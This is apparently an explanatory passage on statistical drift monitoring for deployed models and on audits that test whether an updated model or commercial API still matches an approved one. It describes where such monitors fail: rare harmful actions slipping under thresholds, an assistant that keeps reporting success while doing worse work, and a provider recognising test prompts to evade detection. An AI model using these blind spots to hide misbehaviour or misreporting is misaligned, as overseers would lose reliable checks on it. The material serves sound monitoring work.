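The penalty favours typical answers, which is a drawback when the best answer is unusual. In the folder example, the average distance from a response sampled from the reference is 0.13 for the plain answer and 0.90 for raising a concern. At β = 1, raising a concern would need 0.77 more reward than the plain answer to be chosen, even when someone is using the files.

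## Monitoring a deployed system for drift

To monitor a deployed system for drift, the developer measures the divergence between its recent inputs or outputs and those from a reference period, and someone investigates when the divergence passes a threshold. Both sets of data are usually limited samples, so the divergence is above zero even when the underlying distributions have not changed. Banks have long used this method to monitor credit scorecards, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The best-known drift score and its thresholds come from banking.

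### Setting up a monitor

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes the procedure for Azure, one of the large cloud platforms. Each step involves a choice:

1. Choose a reference. Microsoft recommends training data for monitoring a model's inputs and validation data for monitoring its predictions, and also allows a recent period of production data.
2. Choose the signals, such as an input feature, a prediction or a classifier's score for each output.
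3. Divide each signal into bins, if the measure needs them.
4. Choose a measure and calculate it at regular intervals.
5. Set a threshold for each signal.
6. Decide who responds to an alarm, and how.

Azure's built-in drift signals are for tabular data. For generative AI, it offers a preview feature in which a GPT model scores answers for qualities such as relevance and fluency. To apply a drift measure to a chatbot, a developer first has to turn its answers into categories or scores, as in the folder example.

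Microsoft advises keeping the reference period and the current period separate. If half of the reference records also belong to the current period, the measured gap between the two distributions is half the true gap, and a measure that grows with the square of the gap falls to a quarter of its value. A rolling reference can also miss slow drift, as described earlier.

A change in the measurement may set off an alarm. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries. To prepare a marketing campaign, a new lender checks everyone in the market, and every customer suddenly looks riskier. For a language model, an update to the toxicity classifier could have the same effect, so it makes sense to check the classifier before the model.

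Outcomes can also get worse without the measured distribution changing. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) points out that an economic downturn can make borrowers in every risk group more likely to default while the share of borrowers in each group stays the same. Similarly, an assistant could keep reporting that it did the job in 90 percent of cases while doing the job worse, and a drift measure on those reported categories would stay at zero.

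### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share p of recent records in each bin with the reference share q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The population stability index equals forward KL plus reverse KL, so swapping the two periods doesn't change it. Du Pisanie and Visagie mistakenly call it asymmetric. No bin's term can be negative, so anyone investigating an alarm can see how much each bin contributed.

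Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name "population stability index" (PSI) and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild its model. These thresholds are still in use, for example in Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index*, which gives instructions for a monitoring component. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

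If the mean of a bell curve moves by d standard deviations and its spread stays the same, the PSI is d², so the thresholds correspond to shifts of 0.32 and 0.5 standard deviations. The score in the earlier example, which drifted by 0.3 standard deviations a month, would have a PSI of 0.09 each month when compared with the month before, and would never reach the lower threshold.

In the folder example, the rule gives these results:

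| Change | PSI | Result under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 0.007 | No action |
| Lost concern | 0.71 | Major change |
| Rewording | 0.42 | Major change |

The PSI raises its highest alarm for the harmless rewording and none for the thousandfold rise in the harmful action. It would reach 0.1 only if the assistant took the harmful action in about 1.1 percent of requests, nearly 11,000 times the reference rate, and 0.25 only at about 2.5 percent.

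PSI does better with "lost concern" because it includes the forward KL, which rises sharply when a common output almost disappears. However, this depends on how the code handles empty bins. If the assistant stops raising concerns completely, Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues treat the PSI as infinite. Potgieter and colleagues' formula leaves out any bin that has no recent records, so only the plain answer contributes. The PSI is then 0.015, and the monitor reports no problem.

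This is likely even when the behaviour hasn't disappeared completely, because most samples of 1,000 responses from the "lost concern" model contain no concerns. A developer should therefore test a PSI implementation on a sample with one empty bin. Adding a small amount to every bin avoids both problems, but the size of that amount can determine the result, as the smoothing example in the first section showed.

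### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distance for scores

When a signal's values have a natural order, as toxicity scores between 0 and 1 do, a developer can compare cumulative distributions, which give the share of outputs at or below each value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two such distributions. It doesn't need bins, but du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues point out that it needs ordered values, so it is hard to apply to categories such as the channel through which a customer applied for a loan.

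Because KS takes only the largest gap, it can give the same value for one local change and for many. Du Pisanie and Visagie start from ten bins that each hold 10 percent of borrowers. If one bin falls to 5 percent and the next rises to 15 percent, the PSI is 0.055 and the KS statistic is 0.05. If all ten bins alternate between 5 and 15 percent, the PSI rises to 0.275, but the KS statistic is still 0.05 because each rise cancels the fall before it.

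Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate for a single score. With two samples of equal size, the developer sorts both, pairs the scores by rank, and averages the absolute differences. This average equals the total area between the two cumulative distributions and has the same units as the score. Azure offers a normalised version, which usually means dividing the distance by the standard deviation of the reference data so that one threshold can apply to different signals.

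Neither Wasserstein distance nor the KS statistic is well suited to detecting rare but serious changes. Suppose 0.1 percent of a chatbot's outputs move from a toxicity score of 0.1 to 0.9. Wasserstein distance rises by 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. If every output's score instead rises by 0.01, perhaps because the classifier changed slightly, the distance is 0.01, more than twelve times as large. The KS statistic for the toxic outputs is at most 0.001, however far their scores move. For the uniform rise, the KS statistic depends on how tightly the scores cluster, and it reaches its maximum of 1 if every output started at exactly 0.1.

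### Jensen-Shannon divergence on three scales

JS is popular for monitoring because it has an upper limit, even when a bin is empty. But values labeled JS can be on different scales. Code that uses base-2 logarithms gives JS in bits instead of nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Many tools report the square root, which is a true distance and is usually called JS distance. Microsoft lists "Jensen-Shannon Distance" without giving a formula.

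| Change | JS in nats | JS in bits | Square root of JS in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 0.00034 | 0.00050 | 0.022 |
| Lost concern | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| Rewording | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.1, none of the three changes raises an alarm if the tool reports the divergence in nats or bits, but two do if it takes the square root. A developer who reuses one tool's threshold in another could therefore switch an alarm on or off without noticing.

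For small changes, JS in nats is about one eighth of PSI. A PSI threshold of 0.1 then corresponds to a JS of 0.0125 nats, or 0.018 bits, and the square root of the value in bits is 0.13. A PSI threshold of 0.25 corresponds to 0.031 nats, or 0.045 bits, with a square root of 0.21. The approximation works well for "rewording" but not for "lost concern", where an output nearly disappears and PSI rises much more than JS does.

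### What the cloud platforms provide

The large platforms use different measures and thresholds. For inputs, Microsoft offers JS distance, PSI, normalised Wasserstein distance, the KS test and Pearson's chi-squared test. For predictions, it adds Chebyshev distance, the largest change in the share of any one category. Users set their own thresholds.

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists L-infinity (another name for Chebyshev distance) and JS divergence for categorical features, and only JS divergence for numerical features. The older of Model Monitoring's two versions has a default threshold of 0.3 for every feature. The newer version, which is in preview, defaults to L-infinity for categorical features and JS divergence for numerical features but has no default threshold. A developer might copy a threshold from the sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs*, which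 uses 0.001 for L-infinity and 0.002 for JS divergence.

AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* shows a threshold of 0.1 for categorical data, with a choice between L-infinity and chi-squared. The schema is part of SageMaker Model Monitor, which Amazon closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. Existing customers can still use Model Monitor, but Amazon plans no new features.

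Applying L-infinity to the folder example shows how much these numbers matter:

| Threshold for L-infinity | Rare harm (0.000999) | Lost concern (0.0999) | Rewording (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, Google's older default | No alarm | No alarm | Exactly at the threshold |
| 0.1, AWS schema | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| 0.001, Google's sample code | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The AWS figure triggers an alarm only for the harmless change. "Lost concern" falls just short, because an output that starts at just under 10 percent can't fall by more than that. An L-infinity threshold of 0.1 can't detect the complete loss of a behaviour that made up less than a tenth of outputs unless most of the lost probability moves to a single other output and other changes accompany the loss.

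The lowest threshold isn't practical for samples of ordinary size. In a sample of 10,000 responses, the share of plain answers has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so it would differ from the reference by more than 0.001 in over 80 percent of periods with no change. The default of 0.3 is high enough to miss large shifts. A bell curve would have to move by about 1.45 standard deviations to reach it for JS in bits, or about 1.8 for JS in nats.

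### False alarms and missed changes

The size of the sample and the number of bins determine how large a divergence will be when nothing has changed. PDtoolkit's *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, code for the statistics language R, uses a formula from Yurdakul's work. With b bins, n reference records and m recent records, the average PSI under no change is approximately

(b − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins and 200 records on each side, the average PSI when nothing has changed is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, just below the 0.1 threshold for an investigation. PDtoolkit also uses a chi-squared distribution to calculate how far the PSI can rise by chance. By that calculation, it would exceed 0.1 in about 35 percent of periods with no change. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 5 percent would require a threshold of 0.169. Using twenty bins would raise the average to 0.19, and using five would reduce it to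 0.04.

JS is no less prone to false alarms at the same threshold. With the same ten bins and 200 records, the square root of JS in bits would exceed 0.1 in more than three quarters of periods with no change.

The usual PSI thresholds almost never give false alarms on large samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million samples at each of several sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records, with ten bins and an exactly known reference, and the PSI never reached 0.1. At 100,000 records, a PSI of 0.00017 is enough to reject "no change" at the 5 percent level, and the usual threshold of 0.1 is about 600 times that value.

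Potgieter and colleagues ran similar simulations with small samples. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the PSI reached 0.25, the point at which a bank may have to rebuild its model.

| Recent records | No change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

(Ten equal bins, with an exactly known reference.)

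The paper concludes that the rule calls for a new model too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones. The claim about small samples is well supported, but the claim about large ones is less convincing, because a true PSI of 0.1 is well below 0.25 and a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the true value. Whether a bank should rebuild its model after a change of that size depends on what the change costs, which the simulation didn't cover.

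A statistical test adjusts to the sample size, but it can then react to changes that are too small to matter. For the KS test at the 5 percent level, the threshold for a continuous score is about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

At the 5 percent significance level, the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test flags a gap between the cumulative distributions of more than about 0.136 with 200 records on each side, and more than about 0.006 with 100,000. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example where the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 percent. If the 50 percent reference is treated as exact, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one of every 670 samples. They expect most practitioners to agree that such a small change doesn't make the population unstable.

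Whether the reference is treated as exact or as a sample can also change the result. In one of Potgieter and colleagues' examples from a South African financial company, 50 borrowers should be spread evenly over five risk groups, but the actual counts are 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI is 0.31, which is red under the usual rule. The result is green under critical values based on Yurdakul's work, and amber under the KS test and the researchers' own method. The critical values based on Yurdakul's work assume that the reference is also a sample of 50, which doubles the allowance for chance. If the reference were treated as exact, the same kind of test would give red.

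Monitoring more signals produces more false alarms. With 20 independent signals and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, each check has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. For models with many features, Microsoft suggests monitoring only the most important ones, partly to reduce this noise.

### Setting a tolerance

With enough data, a test will detect almost any change, so several researchers have proposed testing whether the change exceeds a stated tolerance. Potgieter and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between the recent bin shares and the reference shares. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin, and a larger tolerance, such as 2δ. The method then calculates two thresholds that account for the sample size and the number of bins. If the divergence is below the lower threshold, the bank keeps using the model. If it is between the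 two, the bank monitors the model more closely, and if it is above the upper threshold, the bank rebuilds the model.

This is a clear improvement in principle, but the recommended formula for δ partly undoes it. The formula makes δ proportional to the standard error of a bin's share, so the tolerance shrinks as data accumulate. With ten equal bins, δ is 0.94 percentage points for 500 records and 0.47 for 2,000. A bank that considers a half-point change harmless has no reason to reconsider just because it has more customers. It could instead set δ from the cost of a change and keep it fixed.

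The method also doesn't suit rare outcomes, because the larger tolerance can't exceed the smallest reference share, which is one in a million in the folder example. With the paper's settings, the assistant would have to handle about two million requests before the recommended tolerance was that small.

Du Pisanie and Visagie propose the largest relative change in any bin:

max |p − q|/q

This score is 999 for "rare harm", 1 for "rewording" and just under 1 for "lost concern", so it is one of the few drift scores that rank the harmful action first. However, it is noisy in small bins, as the later review by du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues acknowledges. If the unchanged assistant happens to take the harmful action once in 10,000 requests, the score for that period is 99. Du Pisanie and Visagie also suggest leaving out bins that don't affect the decision, such as those for applicants whom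 the bank would reject anyway. A developer could likewise exclude changes in wording.

The review adds two measures that don't depend on sample size. The first is overlap, the probability that two distributions have in common, which equals 1 minus total variation. Overlap is easy to explain to managers, but it has the same weakness as total variation, with values of 0.999 for "rare harm" and 0.70 for "rewording". The second measure weights the change in each bin by how common the bin is, and has a suggested threshold of 0.1. It gives 0.001 for "rare harm", 0.16 for "lost concern" and 0.56 for "rewording".

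### How bins hide changes

Merging bins can hide a change, as happened with the earlier classifier that recorded only whether the assistant did the job. In du Pisanie and Visagie's example, ten bins alternate between 5 and 15 percent. Combining neighbours gives five bins of 20 percent each, and the PSI falls from 0.275 to 0. Developers often merge small bins to avoid noise and empty counts, but rare harms are most likely to fall in those bins.

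The placement of the bin boundaries also affects the PSI. Google's older version divides the range of a numerical feature into equal intervals, whereas scorecards often use bins that each hold the same share of the reference. Suppose 95 percent of a chatbot's outputs have toxicity scores below 0.1. With ten equal intervals, almost all of them fall into the lowest bin, so the PSI doesn't change if typical scores double from 0.03 to 0.06. With ten equally full bins, the top bin starts somewhere below 0.1, so an output that moves from 0.1 to 0.9 stays in the same bin and doesn't change the PSI either.

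A better approach is to merge only outcomes whose differences don't matter. Combining plain and reworded answers removes the false alarm for rewording. Giving harmful actions their own bin keeps them visible, although the bin will usually be too small for PSI with its ordinary thresholds.

### Counting rare events directly

Pearson's chi-squared test, which Azure offers, comes closest to detecting the rare harm. When the reference is known exactly, the test statistic is the number of records times the chi-squared divergence. For 10,000 requests to the "rare harm" model, the statistic is about 9,980, far above the threshold of 7.8 for four categories at the 5 percent level. But the expected number of harmful actions under the reference is only 0.01, which is far too low for that threshold to be accurate. A single harmful action would give a value of about 98, so the test does little more than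 a simple alarm that goes off whenever the action occurs.

It also depends on knowing the reference rate. If the developer has only 10,000 reference requests, those requests will probably contain no harmful actions. Ten harmful actions in the recent period would then give a value of about 10, only slightly above the threshold.

Counting harmful actions and responding to each one is simpler. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, the reference would take the harmful action in about one month in a hundred. The "rare harm" model would take it about ten times a month, and the chance of a month without any is less than one in 20,000. An alarm that goes off at the first harmful action would therefore give a false alarm in about 1 percent of months and almost never miss the change, even though the PSI of 0.007 suggests no change.

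This calculation assumes that the monitor checks every request. Google Cloud lets users monitor only a fraction of requests to reduce costs. If the monitor samples a tenth of them, the expected number of harmful actions in the sample falls from ten to one, and the chance that it contains none that month is 37 percent. A developer can save money by sampling for a broad drift measure, but should check all traffic for serious events if possible.

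Detection also has to be accurate. Suppose a classifier catches every harmful action but wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. It flags about 10 responses in a normal month and about 20 after the change. An alarm set at 19 flags keeps false alarms below 1 percent of months but misses the change 38 percent of the time. A person can solve this by reading the flagged responses, which takes little time because there are only about 20 a month. With ten million requests a month, the classifier would produce about 10,000 false flags, and the developer would need a more accurate classifier or a second automatic check before human review.

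The same method works for scores, so in the toxicity example the developer can count outputs that score above 0.8. If the reference has one such output in 10,000 and another 0.1 percent of outputs move above 0.8, the count for 10,000 outputs rises from about 1 to about 11, while Wasserstein distance rises by only 0.0008. But counting requires the developer to decide in advance which events are serious, so a broad drift measure is still useful for changes that nobody thought to list.

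## Testing whether two versions of a model behave alike

After approving a model, an auditor may have to decide whether an updated version still behaves the same way, or whether a company's API (the interface through which customers send requests) still serves the approved model. The usual drift thresholds come from convention, but an audit should have known error rates. In the formulas below, the approved model is the reference, and the updated or served model replaces the trained model.

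### False alarms and misses

An audit starts from the null hypothesis that the model has not changed and raises an alarm if the outputs would be too unlikely under that hypothesis. A false alarm is an alarm about an unchanged model, and a miss is a failure to flag a changed one.

Total variation determines how well a test can detect a change from a single output. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the missed-change rate is 1 minus the total variation. The best test raises an alarm whenever the output is more probable under the changed model. In the folder example, the sum is 0.70 for "rewording", 0.90 for "lost concern" and 0.999 for "rare harm". Raising alarms at random gives a sum of 1, so a single output is almost useless for detecting the rare harm.

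With more outputs, the best test multiplies their probability ratios and compares the product with a threshold. Stein's lemma describes how fast its errors fall. If the false-alarm rate stays fixed while the number of outputs n grows,

miss rate ≈ exp(−n × forward KL)

Which direction of KL applies depends on which error rate is held fixed. A test with few false alarms has to pass typical samples from the reference. Such a sample is about exp(n × forward KL) times as probable under the reference as under the changed model, so the changed model rarely produces one, and misses fall at a rate given by forward KL. If the miss rate is held fixed instead, false alarms fall at a rate given by reverse KL.

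Setting the error to 5 percent gives n = (ln 20)/KL. The first two rows of the table use this formula, and the last row comes from a direct calculation for a test that keeps both errors to about 5 percent.

| Outputs needed | Rare harm | Lost concern | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| From forward KL, false alarms fixed | 3,000 | 5 | 14 |
| From reverse KL, misses fixed | 510 | 28 | 14 |
| From Hellinger distance | 3,200 | 31 | 29 |
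| Direct calculation | 3,000 | 29 | 25 |

Forward KL gives the right estimate for "rare harm". In 3,000 outputs, the changed model has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of taking the harmful action at least once. The reference has only a 0.3 percent chance, so an alarm that goes off at the first harmful action works well.

For "lost concern" the estimate is far too low. The reference raises no concerns in 59 percent of samples of five, so finding none is weak evidence of a change. A sample must contain 29 outputs for the reference to raise at least one concern 95 percent of the time. The need to limit false alarms determines the sample size here, which is why reverse KL gives nearly the right number.

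*On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (Burnashev, 2022) derives bounds for finite samples that help to identify such cases. The bounds are close together when the total KL is much larger than the standard deviation of the sample's total log-ratio under the reference. For 3,000 outputs in "rare harm", the total KL is 3.0 nats and the standard deviation is 0.4. For five outputs in "lost concern", the total KL is also 3.0 nats, but the standard deviation is 4.7.

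An auditor who wants both errors below δ can avoid choosing a direction. According to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), the number of outputs needed is then ln(1/δ) divided by the squared Hellinger distance, up to a constant factor. The squared Hellinger distance is a symmetric f-divergence:

Squared Hellinger = Σ [√p(y) − √q(y)]²

With a constant of 1, it gives roughly the right number for all three changes.

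These figures assume independent outputs and an auditor who knows both distributions. In practice, the auditor has to learn from samples what has changed, which takes more data. Passing the test on a small sample is also weak evidence that the two versions behave alike, because the "rare harm" model has a 90 percent chance of producing no harmful actions in 100 outputs.

### An audit that places bets

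Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for auditors who can only send prompts and read answers. It treats the evidence as a gambler's wealth, which starts at 1:

1. Send the same prompt to the approved model and the current one.
2. Score each answer from 0 to 1 for one behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the approved model's score b and the current model's score b′.
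3. Put both scores through a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, whose outputs lie between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)]/e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and continue.

Suppose ε is zero. If the model hasn't changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the alarm goes off at a wealth of 20. The auditor can check after every batch and stop at any time, because this bound covers the whole run.

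To audit for "lost concern", the auditor could score an answer 1 if it raises a concern and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network has learned to give 0.4 for a concern and −0.4 for anything else. Whenever the approved model raises a concern and the current one doesn't, the wealth is multiplied by 1.8. When the scores match, the wealth doesn't change. Six prompts where only the approved model raises a concern bring the wealth to 34. Since the approved model raises a concern in a tenth of requests, this takes about 60 requests.

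Richter and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints. Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of the answers. With α = 0.05 and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints further from the original.

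When both sets of answers came from the same original model, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for all three model families. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in 8.3 percent of runs for two of the three. That is only two of the 24 runs per model, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it than this difference. Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection, but the detection rates eventually reached the same level.

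Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, uses betting to test whether a served model matches a local copy of the model it should be. For each request, the local copy generates M fresh answers, and the bet wins if a learned score picks out the served answer from among them. Bortolato proves that the logarithm of the bettor's wealth cannot grow faster, on average, than the reverse KL, measured from the served model to the local copy. Reverse KL therefore limits how quickly a betting audit can gather evidence, whereas forward KL governs the miss rate of an audit with a fixed sample size and false-alarm rate. In an audit of a language-model API, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers cut the number of queries by up to 61 percent.

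### What the scores and the network leave out

The betting audit measures the distance between the two sets of scores as the largest difference that any allowed function φ can produce between its average on one set and its average on the other. The formula resembles the dual form of Wasserstein distance, but it limits the size of φ instead of using a limit set by transport costs.

Because φ is bounded, this distance is always smaller than the total variation between the scores. For "rare harm" it is less than 0.001, and detection is slow even if the score identifies the harmful action perfectly. With the same bets as before, each harmful action multiplies the wealth by 1.8, so it takes six to raise an alarm, which means about 6,000 requests on average. A gambler who knew both distributions could multiply the wealth by almost 1,000 at the first harmful action and stop there, after 1,000 requests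 on average. Bortolato's bets can multiply the wealth by at most M + 1, so large gains are possible only with many local answers per request.

Behaviour that the score doesn't measure has no effect on the distance, as with any classifier. The audit also pools the scores from all prompts. If the assistant stops raising concerns about dangerous requests and starts raising them equally often about harmless ones, both versions have the same distribution of scores and the distance is zero. Separate audits for dangerous and harmless requests would detect this. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not suited to backdoors, which may never show up on ordinary prompts.

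### Kernel tests of what an API serves

A provider can save money by serving a compressed or cheaper model under the original name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test for this by comparing whole answers, without a behaviour score. They use a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two answers, and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k within the reference sample + average k within the API sample − 2 × average k between the samples

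If the models are the same, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and the MMD differs from zero only by chance. To find out how large it can be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times, recalculating it each time.

The kernel determines which answers count as the same. If it is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability. The table applies this kernel and two others to the folder example.

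| Kernel | Rare harm | Lost concern | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes differ | 0.000002 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Plain and reworded answers are 0.9 alike | 0.000002 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Only "done" and "not done" differ | 0.000002 | 0.020 | 0 |

Depending on the kernel, "rewording" counts as the largest change or as no change at all. None of the three kernels helps with "rare harm", because squaring a small change in probability makes it even smaller.

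For long answers, an exact-match kernel is impractical because two samples may not share a single answer. Gao and colleagues instead use a kernel based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. This kernel is sensitive to the broad changes that compression causes, but it barely reflects meaning. Adding a word at the start of an answer shifts every later token, while changing "safe" to "unsafe" near the end may affect only one position.

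They tested the kernel on five Llama and Mistral models that they had compressed or watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each version, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of changes at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code by comparing continuations of Wikipedia articles, although the two tasks have little in common.

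In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's service for one model) that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar each. Eleven behaved differently from the weights Meta released. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But on programming problems, the MMD explained only 39 percent of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

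*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative for auditors who can run the promised model themselves. For each prompt, they take one answer from the API and typically 100 from the local copy. They use the local model to score the tokens in each answer, then rank the API's answer among the local ones by score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

Some audits compare only the property that the customer pays for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) checks whether a reseller delivers the paid level of reasoning effort by betting that an answer at that level will beat a control answer. The null hypothesis is that the reseller cheats. The bet is fair under that hypothesis, so growing wealth is evidence of honesty. This puts the burden of proof on the reseller, whereas in the other audits a provider passes by default if the sample is too small.

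### Detecting a change from one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes in a model using the one-letter prompt "x" and a single output token. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages at two times. A shuffling test like the one for MMD shows whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

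To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of a model, made by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding noise. They applied it to five models with up to eight billion parameters. The AUC in the table is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

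| Method | AUC | Tokens per test, in and out | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Over four months, they also monitored 189 endpoints every hour and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted some of the providers, but none confirmed a change. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

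*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for log-probabilities by looking for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. It sets the temperature as low as possible to magnify small differences between the tokens' scores. If two tokens start out tied, opening a gap of 0.05 between their scores changes the split from 50–50 to 99–1 at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 51–49 at a temperature of 1.

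Each check takes three answers to each of five such prompts and compares them with 50 reference answers per prompt, using total variation. This gave an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange for $2.20 a year, while Hamming MMD needed $67 to reach 0.88. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

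Both methods are good at detecting that a model has changed, but not at identifying what changed. A single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations often triggers them, and new hardware may too. Conversely, a provider could hide a change by recognising the test prompts and continuing to send them to the old model. Inexpensive tests like these are therefore best used to decide when to run a behavioural audit.

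### Setting a tolerance

Bortolato shows that if the test has no tolerance, even a slight difference between the local copy and a correctly served model can make the expected log-wealth grow until a false alarm is certain. Differences in rounding between hardware could be enough to cause this.

Richter and colleagues set ε by measuring a change they consider acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038, which they used as a strict tolerance. The test still detected all five versions that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. But "rare harm" has a distance below 0.001, so even this tolerance would permit the thousandfold rise in harmful actions.

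An acceptable change can also be large. For translation, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by adding worked examples to the prompt. The tolerance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 0.0072, and the test could easily distinguish the model from a specialised multilingual one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the tolerance was 0.0604, and the test found no difference from a larger multilingual model in 600 prompts. The estimated distance also tends to rise as the network gets more training data, so a tolerance from one audit may not suit another.

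Dividing by e^ε preserves the false-alarm guarantee but can let through changes that exceed the tolerance. In the "lost concern" audit, the distance with those bets is 0.08, but the log-wealth grows by only 0.059 per request before the division. With a tolerance of 0.07, the wealth therefore shrinks and the audit will probably never raise an alarm. The formula in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the wealth by

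1 + λ(Z − δ)

where Z is an estimate of the quantity being tested, δ is the tolerance and λ is the size of the bet. If the average of Z exceeds δ at all, the log-wealth grows on average for a small enough λ. With φ(b) − φ(b′) as Z and a tolerance of 0.07, this would detect "lost concern" after roughly 3,000 requests.

An auditor can also list the acceptable versions of the model. Gao and colleagues accept an endpoint if it matches the original at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. *API-TAIL* (2026), which looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, allows 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties.

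The method scores how improbable each answer is under the promised model, then adjusts the temperature in this calculation so that the scores average zero. This removes most of the effect of permitted settings, which shift all the scores together. It then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above zero. The alarm threshold is high enough to keep false alarms to about 5 percent under every listed configuration.

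On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a tenth of 200 requests went to another model, the test detected at least 69 percent of cases in 13 of 16 settings. On longer answers, the test detected 69 percent of cases involving one earlier release of the same model when one provider served it, but none when the developer's own platform did. Adapted versions of the Hamming MMD and rank tests, given the same list of configurations, detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they were tried on. Their thresholds had to allow for the permitted settings, which made them too high to detect a small share of substituted answers.

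An audit needs more queries as the diverted share falls. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that the number grows in inverse proportion to the share when the two models are easy to tell apart, and with the inverse square of the share when they are not. Halving the share can therefore double or quadruple the number of queries needed. Longer answers don't replace extra queries, because the tokens within an answer depend on one another.

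### Planting known changes

Before relying on a test, an auditor can try it on deliberate changes of different sizes, as in TinyChange, to find the smallest change it reliably detects. When Chauvin and colleagues removed random weights, for example, the log-probability test could detect the loss of about one weight in a thousand, while Hamming MMD detected the change only once half were gone.

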